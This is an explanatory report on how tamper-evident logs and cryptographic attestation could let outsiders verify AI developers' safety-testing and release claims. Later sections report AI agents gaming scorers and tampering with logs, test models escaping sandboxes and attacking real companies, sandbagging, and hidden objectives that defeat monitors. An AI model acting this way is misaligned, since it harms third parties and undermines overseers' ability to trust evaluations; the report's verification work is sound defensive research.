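# Tamper-evident logs and cryptographic attestation for AI developers' internal safety processes

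## The claims to be checked and the tools for checking them

Companies that train advanced AI models run safety tests on them, compare the scores with thresholds in their own written policies, and decide on that basis whether to release the models. Tamper-evident logs and cryptographic attestation could let outsiders check what a company reports about this process. A tamper-evident log is a record that nobody can alter without leaving a detectable trace. Cryptographic attestation is a signed statement about a file or a computation, made by a person, a program or a chip, that others can verify mathematically. Here, the developer is the company that trains the model and keeps the records, and the checker is anyone who tries to verify the developer's statements, such as an auditor, a regulator or a member of the public.

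Most outside assessments of leading models currently rely on public information and public products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), and these rarely reveal the precise conditions of an evaluation, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of verification methods, describes developers' unverified reports of evaluation results as easy to obtain and worth "very little confidence" on their own.

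### One announcement, six claims

A hypothetical developer announces that on 3 March it tested checkpoint C with evaluation E, that C scored below the danger threshold, and that a named officer then approved release. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. E is a set of 200 exercises in breaking into computer systems. The developer's policy requires stronger safeguards for any model that solves 50 or more, and the developer says C solved 31.

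That is one sentence in a press release, but a checker has to take it apart:

1. Which model: the weights that took the test were those of C, and C is also what the developer released.
2. Which test: the developer ran evaluation E, all 200 tasks of it, in the version that its policy names.
3. What result: C really solved 31 tasks.
4. What order: the test ended before the officer approved release.
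5. Who approved: the named officer made the decision, and not a deputy or a script using the officer's account.
6. Nothing left out: no other run exists that would change the picture, such as one on 1 March in which C solved 70.

The announcement states five of these claims and only implies the last. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains that financial auditing standards separate occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the record contains every event), and that each needs its own evidence.

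It is hard to establish which model took a test, because the model behind a public name can change. In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o in a way that made it noticeably sycophantic, then rolled the change back within four days, all under the same name. Researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, recount the episode and examine the most detailed identifier that OpenAI supplies with its models' answers. Over two months they collected 69,600 observations across six model names, and none of the names referred to a stable configuration, not even the dated versions that customers use to avoid unexpected changes. The weights did not necessarily keep changing, since a hosted system also includes instructions, filters and serving software, all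 of which can affect a safety result. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that customers of a cloud service also have no guarantee that the intended model produced a given answer.

The evidence about order and approval tends to be spread across several places. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe organisations whose records of a deployment are scattered across experiment trackers, build logs, configuration files and email threads. Their scenarios concern a bank and a hospital system, but a frontier developer faces the same difficulty. The test score is in one system, the officer's "go ahead" is in an inbox, and nothing links the two. They propose a single chronological ledger that records approvals and waivers alongside the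 technical events they refer to.

A claim also has to be precise enough that a check could show it to be false. Zhao, writing about AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks), asks for four things to be specified before anyone opens a record: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these. "C scored below the danger threshold" is more precise, but it still needs a policy version and a list of the runs that count. The claim means something different if the developer may run E five times and report the lowest score.

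In AI policy, the idea of phrasing such statements so that others can test them goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which grew out of an April 2019 workshop and had authors from OpenAI, Google, Intel and many universities. Many AI companies had by then adopted ethics principles, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether the companies followed them. The report defined verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be assessed with evidence and arguments, and it recommended ten mechanisms for supporting them. Nearly everything proposed since builds on two of these mechanisms, secure hardware for machine learning and audit trails, which the report compared with the flight recorders of commercial aircraft. OpenAI, where Brundage then worked, said that it would look to adopt several of the ten. Narrow properties are easier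 to verify than the broad ones people care about, the report warned, and a claim can be verifiable without anyone having verified it.

### Why the developer's own database is not enough

A developer of any size already keeps its test results in a database, with passwords, permissions, backups and a history of changes. These protections keep strangers out, but they do not stop the developer from altering its own results. Suppose C solved 71 tasks. An administrator can change the 71 to 31, backdate the edit to 3 March, and delete it from the change history, which is stored on a machine the developer runs. The developer also controls the backups. A checker who then queries the database finds 31 and no sign that the number was ever different.

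All six claims have this problem. The letter C in the model column is only a label, which the developer can attach to another file. The date is whatever the developer's clock showed or somebody typed. The approval is a row containing a name. A deleted run leaves no gap in an ordinary database.

Could a careful reader spot the tampering anyway? Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on the logs that agent software keeps of its own runs. They took 115 such records, altered each in one place, and asked AI models and people to tell altered copies from clean ones. One model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones. Another caught 85%, but it also raised the alarm on 42% of the clean records. Human annotators, by majority of three, caught 37%. The researchers had refined the alterations until they were hard to see, so clumsier forgeries would presumably fare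 worse; a developer with something to hide has every reason to take the same care. The same team looked through sixteen agent frameworks for any record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. (A language model did the reading of the source code. A second model, from another company, also found none.)

### Who might cheat, and what the checker may see

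Security engineers begin with a threat model, a statement of who might attack a system and with what powers. The threat model here is awkward because the main suspect is the developer, which keeps the records. It owns the computers, employs the people who write the records and chooses what to write down. It also has a motive. In their 2026 report, Brundage and colleagues point to pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow a review or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule.

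The cheater may also be a single insider, such as an engineer who reruns a failed test until it passes and deletes the failures, or an AI agent. An agent that runs evaluations or maintains the developer's infrastructure can have the same permissions as that engineer, and may be able to reach the records of its own tests. In both cases the developer is the checker's ally, and a second team with separate passwords helps a good deal. A second team helps very little if the developer as a whole is cheating, because both teams answer to the same management.

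The threat model also assumes that no one can break well-studied cryptography and that the developer does not control every outside party.

How much suspicion an audit should allow for depends partly on price. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels. At the lowest, which they estimate very roughly at $300,000 to $600,000 per engagement, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect deliberate concealment. For the highest level, which assumes a well-resourced company that exploits every opportunity to cheat, Brundage and colleagues call for tamper-evident logging and hardware attestation. In January 2026 they judged that level infeasible for the time being.

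The checker works under restrictions as well, since it has to verify statements about files that it is not allowed to open. A developer will not hand over the weights of a model that cost a fortune to train and that a thief could run without any safeguards. Publishing the 200 exercises in E would give attackers instructions. It would also spoil the test, since later models might train on the answers, a problem known as contamination. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists contamination, trade secrets and privacy among the likely objections to releasing evaluation logs. Sometimes the questions also have to be kept from the developer, so that it cannot train a model to behave well on those questions in particular. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes evaluations in which the developer never sees the questions and the evaluator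 never sees the weights.

### Five tools in plain words

A hash is a fixed-length string that a public formula computes from a file of any size. One common version produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, the smallest change gives an entirely different one, and no one can feasibly find two files that share a string. If the weights of C, hundreds of gigabytes, hash to a string beginning 7b1e, changing one weight might produce a string beginning c40a. This weight hash can therefore identify the exact model, which a product name cannot do. However, someone must compute the hash from the real file, and a checker who isn't allowed access to the weights cannot do so.

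A commitment fixes a piece of data now and keeps it hidden until its owner reveals it. On 3 March the developer takes the result "31 of 200", appends a long random number, hashes the two together and publishes the hash. In June it discloses the result and the random number, and anyone can check them by recomputing the hash. The developer has no way to make a different result, such as 25, match the published hash. The random number is needed because E allows only 201 possible scores, from 0 to 200, and without it an outsider could hash all of them and see which one matched. A tree of hashes, known as a Merkle tree, lets the developer commit to thousands of records with a single published string and later reveal just one of them.

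To make digital signatures, a person or machine holds two linked keys, one private and one public. The private key produces a signature for one particular file. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that file and that no one has changed it since. The officer in the example might sign the sentence "I approve release of the model with weight hash 7b1e…". If someone later substitutes another model's hash, the signature will not verify. The wording matters because the developer could place a signature on the bare word "approved" beside any model. Zhao constructs a teaching case with a similar problem, in which an email agent's chat window logged a user's confirmation, but the firm's authorisation server held no approval naming that recipient and that attachment. Under the firm's policy, the confirmation did not count as authorisation.

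Hardware attestation moves the signing into a chip. The manufacturer builds a private key into the processor, where the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read it. When a program starts, the chip hashes it and signs the hash, and a remote checker compares the signed hash with the hash of the program both sides agreed on. Brundage and colleagues gave much the same description in 2020. The program usually runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated and encrypted area of the processor. In the example, the agreed program would load the weights and the exercises inside the TEE, run the test, and send out a signed note with the hash of the weights, the hash of E and the score of 31. The checker would see this note but not the weights or the exercises.

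A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The classic illustration involves a red ball, a green ball and a friend who cannot tell those colours apart. The friend hides the balls behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and you say whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, you would be guessing, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the friend can be confident that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red. Mathematical versions do the same for computations on committed data. The developer could prove that the number inside its sealed commitment is below 50 without disclosing that it is 31. More ambitiously, it could prove that weights with hash 7b1e produce that score on the committed exercises.

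### Which tool is aimed at which claim

| Claim | Tools aimed at it | What they are meant to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | Hash, hardware attestation, zero-knowledge proof | A fixed identity for C, and evidence that weights with that identity took the test |
| Which test | Commitment, hardware attestation, zero-knowledge proof | A version of E fixed before the run, and evidence that the run used it |
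| What result | Hardware attestation, zero-knowledge proof | Evidence that the score came out of the run and not from a keyboard |
| What order | Hash, commitment | An approval that contains the hash of the finished result, so that it must be the later of the two |
| Who approved | Digital signature | A link between the decision and one person's key |
| Nothing left out | Commitment, in part | A list of runs fixed in advance, against which a missing run would show |

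Published designs nearly always combine several of these tools. To show that a developer tested the same model it trained and later deployed, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes using a TEE to hash the weights and the code that runs them at each stage and compare the results. *Attestable Audits* (2025) makes the comparison part of the test. The TEE hashes the model it receives and aborts if the hash differs from the one in an earlier attestation.

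The most complete small example comes from outside AI safety. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) concerns an agency that uses an AI model to assess funding applications. The model runs in a TEE, which produces a signed bundle. The bundle goes into an append-only log, where others can detect any later change or deletion. An applicant who disputes the outcome can then check five things: that a genuine chip signed the bundle, that the approved model, scoring rules and instructions were loaded, that the output is unaltered, that the file assessed is the file submitted, and that a trusted clock stamped the bundle before the dispute began. For checkpoint C, these checks would provide evidence about the model, the test, the result and part of the order. The officer's approval would need a separate signature.

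These tools are least suited to checking the claim that nothing was left out, because each of them works on a record or a run that somebody has chosen to present. If the developer tested C on 1 March and logged nothing, there is no hash to compare and no signature to examine. For their highest level of assurance, Brundage and colleagues therefore add other kinds of evidence: accounts of how the company used its computing power, which might expose a system that auditors never saw; random sampling of logs; and protected channels and bounties for employees who know of something missing.

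## How append-only logs work

In the developer's own database, changing a 71 to a 31 leaves no trace. An append-only log stores the same records in a way that exposes such a change, provided that someone outside the developer has kept a copy of one short string. Take eight records about checkpoint C:

1. the weight hash of C
2. the hash of evaluation E
3. the start of the run
4. the result of E
5. the result of a second evaluation
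6. the result of a third evaluation
7. the safety team's review
8. the officer's approval

The developer writes the first six on 3 March and the last two on 4 March.

### A chain of hashes

The simplest append-only log is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a record and the hash of the previous entry. Entry 5 contains the hash of entry 4, entry 4 contains the hash of entry 3, and so on.

Suppose record 4 says that C solved 71 tasks, and during the night of 3 March the developer changes this to 31. The hash of entry 4 used to begin with 9d02 and now begins with 58fa, but entry 5 still contains the old hash. Anyone who hashes entry 4 again and compares the result with the hash in entry 5 will see the mismatch.

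The developer can repair this by writing 58fa into entry 5. That changes the hash of entry 5, so entry 6 needs correcting too. A developer that holds the whole chain can easily make these corrections, since an ordinary laptop can recompute a very long chain in seconds. The resulting chain is internally consistent, with 31 recorded in it.

The developer cannot change a copy of a hash that someone else holds, though. If an auditor recorded the hash of entry 6 on the evening of 3 March, the rewritten chain will not match it. The hash of entry 3 would not have revealed the change, because the first three entries are the same in both versions. A saved hash can reveal changes only to its own entry and earlier ones, so the developer has to give the auditor a new hash regularly.

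The idea comes from *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991), which proposed a digital equivalent of the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make tampering hard to hide. In the scheme, a time-stamping service issues signed certificates, each containing details of the one before. To back-date a document, the service would have to insert it between certificates that other clients already hold. Haber and Stornetta thought the only possible fraud was to prepare an entire fake chain, long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. A company called Surety has run a chain of this kind since 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), and in 2018 its current hash still appeared in the *New York Times*, so a forger would also have had to change the newspaper.

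### Intruders and dishonest operators

Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, from the late 1990s, describes a log for a machine that keeps accurate records until an intruder takes it over. The log adds a secret key to the chain. The machine uses the key to compute an authentication code for each new entry, then hashes the key to get the next key and erases the old one. Because the hash can't be reversed, an intruder who arrives after entry 6 finds only the key for entry 7 and cannot forge the codes on the first six. A trusted machine elsewhere holds the first key, from which it can derive all the others and check every code.

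Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that an intruder controls whatever the machine logs after the break-in and can also delete old entries, although the trusted machine will detect the deletion when it next checks the log. The scheme would work well against an engineer or an AI agent who gets into the test records and wants to remove a failure, as long as a second team or an auditor holds the first key. It protects much less against the developer as a whole, which could secretly keep a copy of the first key and forge any entry.

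Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, made the harsher assumption that the party keeping the log is its sole author and may be dishonest throughout. They concluded that such an operator must prove, whenever a checker asks, that a given entry is in the log and that the current log is consistent with every earlier version. A hash chain can support both proofs, but the checker has to process everything in between. In a log of 80 million events, proving that a randomly chosen event was present would take 40 million hashes on average, or 800 megabytes. They reduced this to about 3 kilobytes by using a tree.

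### A tree over eight records

Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) used trees of hashes so that time-stamps would take less storage and less work to verify. Crosby and Wallach later added an efficient way to compare successive versions of a growing tree. The public logs of website certificates use essentially the same structure, and the rules below for those logs come from *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling.

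The developer hashes each of the eight records, which gives H1 to H8. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains:

```
                      H1-8 (root)
                 /                  \
            H1-4                      H5-8
          /      \                  /      \
      H1-2        H3-4          H5-6        H7-8
      /  \        /  \          /  \        /  \
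    H1    H2    H3    H4      H5    H6    H7    H8
```

The top hash, or root, depends on every record beneath it. The developer signs the root and publishes it.

**Proving that a record is in the log.** An auditor who holds the root H1-8 asks to see record 4. The developer sends the record and three hashes: H3, H1-2 and H5-8. The auditor then

- hashes record 4 to get H4,
- hashes H3 with H4 to get H3-4,
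- hashes H1-2 with H3-4 to get H1-4,
- hashes H1-4 with H5-8 and compares the result with the published root.

If the two match, record 4 was in the log, in fourth place, when the developer published that root. This is an inclusion proof. If the developer had sent a record with 31 in place of the original 71, it would have needed three other hashes that led to the same root, which no one can feasibly find. The auditor learns nothing about the other seven records except some hashes.

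H3-4 is the hash of a string made up of H3 and H4, so a dishonest developer might present that string as a record. To prevent this, the rules require putting a 0 byte in front of every record and a 1 byte in front of every pair of hashes before hashing, so the two can't be confused.

Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by one hash. A log of eight entries needs three hashes, and a log of sixteen needs four. A log of one million entries needs about 20, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes per hash, that proof takes 640 bytes. A billion entries would need 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

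**Proving that nobody has rewritten the log.** On the evening of 3 March the log had six records, and its root was the hash of H1-4 joined with H5-6. By the next evening it had eight records and the root H1-8. An auditor who had kept the first root wanted to know whether the developer had only added records since then, so the developer sent the hashes H5-6, H7-8 and H1-4.

The auditor uses them in two checks. Hashing H1-4 with H5-6 should give the old root. Hashing H5-6 with H7-8 gives H5-8, and hashing H1-4 with that should give the new root. If both roots match, the first six records are the same in both logs and in the same order. If the developer changed record 4 overnight, H1-4 changed too, and no single value of H1-4 can produce both roots. The auditor can check this consistency proof without reading any records, and for a million entries it takes at most 21 hashes.

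Neither proof is automatic. Crosby and Wallach insist that a log is tamper-evident only if people examine it, since an operator who knows that nobody will check a root can safely falsify the entries under it. They assume at least one incorruptible auditor, and they want whoever submits an entry to pass the resulting root to auditors immediately. They allow auditors to check only a random selection of roots, because an operator who tampers regularly will almost certainly be caught. An operator can also show the auditor and the regulator different versions of the log, which they will discover only if they compare roots or if independent parties countersign the roots.

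### Asking for every run of a test

An inclusion proof covers only one record, but to check the developer's sixth claim, that it left nothing out, a checker needs to see every run of E on checkpoint C. Crosby and Wallach's method helps with this. Each entry has a label, and each point in the tree has a summary of the labels below it, which is included in the hash. If the label is "run of E on C", a checker can ask for all entries with that label. The developer returns them along with the parts of the tree that it skipped, and the checker can confirm from the summaries that no skipped part contains a run with that label.

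The developer could then no longer show the run that scored 31 and hide a logged run that scored 70. But the method depends on events being labeled correctly when they are logged, and Crosby and Wallach trusted whoever submitted the events to do this. Here the developer submits them, and it might label an embarrassing run "debugging".

The same summaries let an operator delete old entries and prove that it deleted only what the rules permit, which could matter for records containing personal data. In one test on a log of four million events, Crosby and Wallach deleted everything except the entries from one computer. They kept 1.9% of the events, and the remaining tree was 2.3% of its original size.

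### Public log, secret contents

These proofs don't require the public to read the records. Haber and Stornetta's clients sent the time-stamping service only the hash of a document, which kept the document private and reduced the amount of data sent. A design draft for Sigsum, an open-source log, describes a public record of signed checksums. In the grant-assessment design, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, the agency logs one hash of the file the applicant sent and another of the cleaned-up text that the model will read. An applicant can later check the file and the text against these hashes without the agency publishing either document.

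Plain hashes hide long, unpredictable documents well, but a record containing only "pass" or "fail" is even easier to guess than a score out of 200. Adding a date and a model name helps very little when the outsider can guess those too. Inclusion proofs make this worse, because proving that record 4 is in the log means sending H3, the hash of the record next to it. An auditor with permission to read only record 4 could then test guesses about record 3 against H3.

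As with the sealed test score, the developer can prevent this by hashing each record together with a long random number, called a salt. Each record needs a different salt, because if they all shared one, opening one record to an auditor would let that auditor guess all the others.

To open a record, the developer gives an authorised checker the text, the salt and an inclusion proof. The checker hashes the text with the salt and follows the path up to the public root. A record cannot be verified without its salt, so the developer has to store the salts as carefully as the records. Salting does not hide how many entries the log has or when they arrived, and competitors might infer from a burst of entries that a release is near.

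Schneier and Kelsey offer another way to control access, for a checker who should hold the whole log but read only some of it. The logging machine encrypts each entry with a separate key and computes the chain over the encrypted text. A checker can verify the entire chain without reading any entries, then ask the trusted machine for the keys to particular ones. Those keys let the checker read the entries but not alter them.

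### Cost and available software

Crosby and Wallach tested their prototype on 80 million events, which they made by replaying a four-day record from their department's servers twenty times. On one core of a desktop processor, it added 1,750 events a second and spent more than 80% of the time signing the roots. Moving the signing to other hardware would raise the rate to 10,500 events a second. The tree nearly doubled the storage needed, adding 13.6 gigabytes to 14.0 gigabytes of events, because each event was only a single line of text. It added about 170 bytes per event, so a million safety records would need about 170 extra megabytes, which is trivial beside the size of the evaluation transcripts themselves.

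Current software is faster. A Google team maintains Tessera, an open-source library for building such logs. Transparency.dev's *Tessera v1.0 is here* announces Tessera's general release as the successor to Trillian, which has supported public logs of certificates and software for years. Transparency.dev's *Tessera Storage Performance* reports that, in tests, the smallest free virtual machine on Google's cloud accepted more than 1,500 entries a second, and a server with fast solid-state disks accepted about 10,000. A developer logging a million safety records a day would need a log that accepts about 12 a second.

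Adding a log to an existing system can take little code. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, added one to a server that looks up people's encryption keys with a 250-line change, using Tessera and storing the log as ordinary files. In trials described in *Certificate Transparency* (2025), the hosting company IPng found that a set-up based on cloud-style storage and a database was slower and harder to run.

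Readers can add to the cost of running a log. Transparency.dev's *I built a new Certificate Transparency log in 2024* describes a demonstration log that was soon sending out more than 300 gigabytes a day because several people had started monitoring it. A developer's log of salted hashes would have much less data to send, since the complete tree for a million records fits in about 64 megabytes.

*Running production-grade logs safely with Tessera* (Boneff and Ng, 2025) lists deployments for software signatures and website certificates. An AI developer could reuse the tree, the proofs and the storage unchanged, but it would have to build the part that collects safety records from its own systems, salts them and controls who may open them.

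## What a valid record does not prove

Suppose nobody rewrites the log, everyone sees the same version, and no one steals a key. A checker who verifies record 4, "C solved 31 of 200", then knows that the holder of a particular key made that entry, that it sits between records 3 and 5, and that it has not changed since. The checker still does not know whether C solved 31 tasks. If somebody saw 71 on the screen and typed 31 into the log, every hash and signature would verify, because they were computed from the false number.

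A perfect log does the following for the six claims about checkpoint C:

| Claim | What the log settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | The developer recorded weight hash 7b1e for this run | Whether weights with that hash took the test, and whether the developer released them |
| Which test | The developer recorded the hash of E before it recorded a result | Whether the run used that version, and all 200 tasks |
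| What result | The developer recorded 31 and has not revised it | Whether C solved 31 |
| What order | The result entry came before the approval entry | Whether the test had really ended by then |
| Who approved | The officer's key signed the approval | Whether the officer was the one using the key |
| Nothing left out | Nobody removed an entry after logging it | Whether every run got an entry |

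Of these claims, the log comes closest to settling the order, since it completely fixes the sequence of the entries. For the others, it gives the checker only a statement that the developer can't take back. Records about safeguards have the same limit. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), a paper on making the evidence behind AI answers visible, warns that signed records do not establish that a system enforced its access controls.

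### How an authentic entry can mislead

The simplest way for a valid record to be false is for a person or an AI agent to deliberately enter false information when the record is written. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents taking a hacking test in July 2026 spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting cheats, and tried to tamper with logs along the way. If an agent alters a file before the logging program hashes it, the log will preserve the altered version.

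An entry can also be an honest mistake. A scoring script might count every timed-out task as a failure and give C a score of 31 instead of 60, and an engineer might sign that score believing it was correct.

An entry can also be accurate when the test behind it is weak. In May 2026 METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, agreed that the risk had been low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A signature on a "below threshold" judgement would not have resolved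 that disagreement.

Finally, the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. C solves 31 tasks when it could have solved 70, and the developer records the score correctly. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes it as well known that tests give only a lower bound on capability. C's score therefore shows only that it can solve at least 31 tasks. The developer's policy depends on whether C can solve 50, so it needs an upper bound. Hardware that produces the record itself would rule out the mistyped score, but it would still certify a score that the model had lowered on purpose.

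### Isolated on paper

Anthropic uses capture-the-flag exercises to test how well its models can hack. In these exercises, a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, a security-testing company, built some of the environments. The model had internet access, but neither company knew this, and the instructions said that it had none.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic started searching its own transcripts two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents across six of 141,006 runs, the earliest from April. In four runs Claude attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and it got into a database holding several hundred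 rows of real data. Another model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. A third scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Anthropic reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, such events occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run.

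If an engineer had signed a configuration record reading "network access: none" for each of these runs and put it in an append-only log, every check on the log would have passed even though the records were wrong. An auditor who used Crosby and Wallach's labels to ask for every run with internet access would have received an empty list and a valid proof that the list was complete.

Anthropic's real search had a similar problem. It covered the runs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet, but missed a set of transcripts that also had access. In August, staff came across these while gathering material for METR and found a fourth incident in them, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan picked out, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

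A commentary in SC Media, a security trade publication, argues that every run should leave a dated record of the environment's version and its effective network policy, so that a tester who discovers a fault can tell which past runs it affected. To record the effective policy, a program can try to contact an outside address just before the run and log whether it got through. A form marked "isolated" would show only that somebody believed the network was isolated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks for a check of the isolation before every evaluation. It also concedes that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact.

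The later review was possible because the transcripts recorded what the models did, regardless of the intended set-up. Ordinary stored files were enough because Anthropic wanted to find the incidents. An outsider who doubted the company's motives would have needed hashes fixed when the transcripts were created to confirm that the copies they received matched the originals.

A genuine transcript can accurately record what a model wrote and still mislead readers about why it acted. In July, based on the model's written reasoning, Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real systems believing they were part of the simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the package, from points partway through the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs of the real internet made little difference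 to what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The same written reasoning would also have misled one of Anthropic's new automated monitors, which accepted that the environment was simulated.

### How much a clean result is worth

For tests that look for harmful behaviour and find none, the strength of the evidence can be calculated. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses: the model produces harmful output at some worrying rate *p*, or at half that rate. After *n* independent prompts without a single harmful answer, the odds in favour of the worrying hypothesis are multiplied by

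((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2))^*n*

Suppose record 5 in the developer's log reports 520 harmful requests to C and no harmful answers. The same entry can be strong or weak evidence, depending on the worrying rate. If that rate is 1 in 100, the formula gives 0.07, so the odds fall about fourteenfold, which is strong evidence. For a rate of 1 in 1,000 it gives 0.77, and for 1 in 10,000 it gives about 0.97, which is hardly any evidence.

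Kaur defines the *evidential ceiling* of a test as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk, within a fixed testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds of elevated risk for harms rarer than about 14 in a million. Cutting the odds tenfold takes 458 clean prompts for a harm with a rate of 1 in 100, and 46,049 for one with a rate of 1 in 10,000. Kaur concludes that benchmarks work well for common harms, but that developers should look for other evidence about the rarest ones.

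The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and the main result is robust. Replacing the half-as-risky model with a perfectly safe one helps only about as much as doubling the number of prompts. The budget of 100,000 is a less secure assumption. Anthropic's July search alone covered more runs than that, though across several models and many different exercises. The assumption that prompts are independent is a bigger worry, because benchmarks often include many variations on one prompt. With groups of 25 similar prompts and a modest correlation within each group, Kaur's correction reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 150.

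The misconfigured evaluations involved six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. If such runs occurred independently at that rate, a batch of 10,000 would contain none about 65% of the time, and a signed record of that clean batch would be accurate.

Skilled attackers can do much better than a list of prompts. Suppose a red-team campaign, in which experts try to provoke the harm and adapt as they go, succeeds against 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign gives as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 1 in 1,000. But someone has to measure the 90% by running the campaign against a model known to have the dangerous ability, and the figure would be too high for a model that behaves differently when tested.

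What a developer logs matters because an inclusion proof cannot recover a number that was never written down. Kaur cites the documentation for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported a harmful response on 4 of 328 prompts. The company sampled five answers per prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not say how many were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per answer, which is what users would experience. Kaur, who works at the research lab of the security vendor APIsec, proposes a reporting template that would fill such gaps with exact counts, the unit counted, the number of answers per prompt and the measured success rate of the attack.

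### Two models with the same log

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) examines claims that no number of prompts would settle, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objective. A model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same behavioural record as a model that never had one. Two developers could therefore publish identical logs even if only one of their models were safe.

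Some researchers call a safety claim *fragile* if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not justify inferring the claim from the test results. Tamper-evident records help with reproducible checking, but they do not strengthen that inference.

They also compare 21 governance instruments, mostly laws and official guidelines. For each, they assess how much access to a model the accepted evidence requires, on a five-step scale that starts with putting questions to the model, and how much access outside verifiers routinely get. The difference is the *audit gap*. Each of their seven main cases has a gap for at least one of its claims. Singapore's AI Verify testing framework does best, because many of its claims concern measurable properties such as bias and robustness. California's SB-53 does worst, because checking its claims about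 catastrophic capability would require access that verifiers do not have at scale.

These ratings deserve some caution because Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary legal text, and what a law "presupposes" is partly their own judgement. They accept that a company can comply with a statute by vouching for itself. The gap therefore measures how far outsiders can verify a claim, and is only weak evidence about whether a company has broken the law.

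They propose adding evidence from inside the model, such as readings from linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. In one result they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The objection they take most seriously is that a probe may give consistent readings without tracking what matters, which would replace one fragile assurance with another. They answer that three separate kinds of internal evidence should agree, and that governments should narrow their demands if a pilot fails.

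The Mythos 5 incident partly supports the objection. Anthropic had complete access to its own model, but its interpretability work only weakly suggested that the model's statements differed from its internal state. A behavioural method, rerunning the model with edited evidence, was more informative. Seth and Sankarapu's argument is hard to rebut when the checker has only a finished record. It is less decisive when the checker can rerun the same model under conditions the model did not expect, which is a good reason to keep the weights, prompts and environment along with the score.

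### When a fixed statement deters

A valid record may be false, but it still commits the developer to one version of events. To deceive, the developer has to record the false version at the time of the entry, before it knows what will leak, and keep every later entry consistent with it. Without a log, it could wait until it came under suspicion and fit its story to what its questioners already knew.

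The public statements about Irregular's environments show why this would be useful. Anthropic says each of its three July incidents involved a different fictional scenario, while Irregular says the issue originated in a single evaluation scenario. Woodward, an outside expert quoted by The Record, objected that Irregular presented the matter as one incident while also writing of many: "Both cannot be true." Perhaps the companies mean different things by "scenario". Configuration records committed before the incidents came to light would show which environments shared which settings, and neither company could have revised them after reading the other's account.

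A log can also help employees. Suppose an engineer saw C solve 71 tasks and kept a copy of the transcript. If the developer had logged the transcript's hash, the engineer could use the salt and the inclusion proof to show a regulator that the developer had committed to that file. If the developer logged only the score, the engineer could at least point to the signed score of 31, which the signer would have to defend.

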